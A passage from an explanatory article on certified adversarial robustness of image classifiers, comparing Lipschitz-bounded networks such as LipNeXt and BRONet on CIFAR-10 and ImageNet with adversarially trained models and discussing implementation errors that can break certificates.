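| SLL (2023) | 236 million | 73.3% | 64.8% | 55.7% | 47.1% |
| BRONet (2025) | 68 million | 81.6% | 70.6% | 57.2% | 42.5% |
| LipNeXt (2026) | 64 million | 81.5% | 71.2% | 59.2% | 45.9% |
| LipNeXt (2026) | 256 million | 85.0% | 73.2% | 58.8% | 43.3% |
| BRO layers, extra images | 68 million | 87.2% | 78.3% | 67.4% | 54.5% |
| LipNeXt, extra images | 512 million | 92.7% | 81.7% | 68.6% | 55.8% |

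Progress has been much faster at small radii than at large ones. Without extra images, AOL still has the best result at 108/255, though its clean accuracy is 13 points below that of the larger LipNeXt. Quadrupling LipNeXt's size improved accuracy at radii of zero and 36/255 but reduced it at the larger radii, which Hu and colleagues attribute to overfitting. The extra images helped most at these larger radii, raising the 256-million-parameter network's accuracy at 108/255 from 43.3% to 54.9%.

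The certified radii are small. A perturbation of length 36/255, spread evenly over a CIFAR-10 image, changes each colour value by about 0.65 of a step on the scale from 0 to 255. At length 108/255, the change is about 1.9 steps, which is about a quarter of the 8 steps allowed by the ℓ∞ limit of 8/255.

#### Results on ImageNet

On ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes, a LipNeXt network with 2 billion parameters reached 57.0% clean accuracy and 41.2% certified accuracy at 36/255. BRONet had reached 52.3% and 40.7% with extra generated images, which this LipNeXt network did not use. A second LipNeXt network, trained for a radius of 1, reached 41.0% clean and 22.4% certified accuracy, compared with 18.8% and 14.2% for a much smaller earlier network.

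Adding width raised certified accuracy more than adding depth. In tests on 400 of the classes at a radius of 1, making a 32-layer network four times as wide raised it from 22.9% to 30.0%, while deepening another network from 32 to 128 layers raised it only from 26.2% to 26.8%.

Brau and colleagues' October 2026 tutorial describes no newer type of layer, but researchers have extended strict bounds to other tasks. In *Fast and Flexible Robustness Certificates for Semantic Segmentation*, Massena, Friedrich and colleagues (2025) certify networks that label every pixel of a street scene. Their method is about 600 times faster than randomized smoothing, which gets a probabilistic guarantee by running a network on many noisy copies of the input.

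#### Errors in the implementation

All these certificates assume that the software keeps each layer at norm 1. *Orthogonium* (Boissin, Mamalet and colleagues, 2026) describes a shared library of such layers, whose tests found critical errors in existing implementations. Rounding can also break this assumption. LipNeXt trains in a 16-bit format, and Brau and colleagues warn that its bound then depends on the arithmetic of the whole pipeline. A 32-block LipNeXt multiplies by an orthogonal matrix 96 times, so if each matrix's norm exceeded 1 by 0.1%, the product bound would rise by about 10%.

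### Certified accuracy and accuracy under attack

The best comparison with adversarial training uses RobustBench's ℓ2 track for CIFAR-10, which limits perturbations to 0.5. *MeanSparse* (Amini, Teymoorianfard and colleagues, 2024) reports the highest accuracy under AutoAttack, 87.28%, achieved by modifying an already adversarially trained network that had scored 84.97%. LipNeXt's certified accuracy is 55.8% at a radius of 108/255, or about 0.42, and Hu and colleagues give no figure for 0.5. If accuracy kept falling as it does between the published radii, it would be about 49% at 0.5, nearly 40 points below the empirical record.

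The difference in accuracy on clean images has almost disappeared. LipNeXt reaches 92.7%, while Bunzel gives an average of 93.8% for the ten most robust models on the ℓ2 track.

Certified accuracy is a lower limit on a network's true robust accuracy, and accuracy under attack is an upper limit. Li and colleagues measured 58.3% certified accuracy and 64.1% accuracy under a PGD attack for their larger BCOP network, so its true robust accuracy at the radius tested lies between those two figures.

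The gap between LipNeXt and the adversarially trained record is much wider, and loose proofs may not explain all of it. In the LiST experiments, the most robust network with a fixed bound kept only 51.8% accuracy under AutoAttack at 0.5. That network was trained differently from LipNeXt, but its result suggests that strictly bounded networks are also easier to attack than the best adversarially trained ones. This may be because the outputs of adversarially trained networks can change steeply between the classes.

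The record-holding network is an extreme case of this freedom. Amini and colleagues replace any value close to its channel's average with that average before each activation function. The output jumps when a value crosses the edge of this range, so the modified network generally has no finite Lipschitz constant and no certificate of the kind described here. The gradient is zero inside the range, which may also prevent gradient-based attacks from finding useful directions. AutoAttack includes one attack that needs no gradients, but an attack designed for this modification might still lower the 87.28%.
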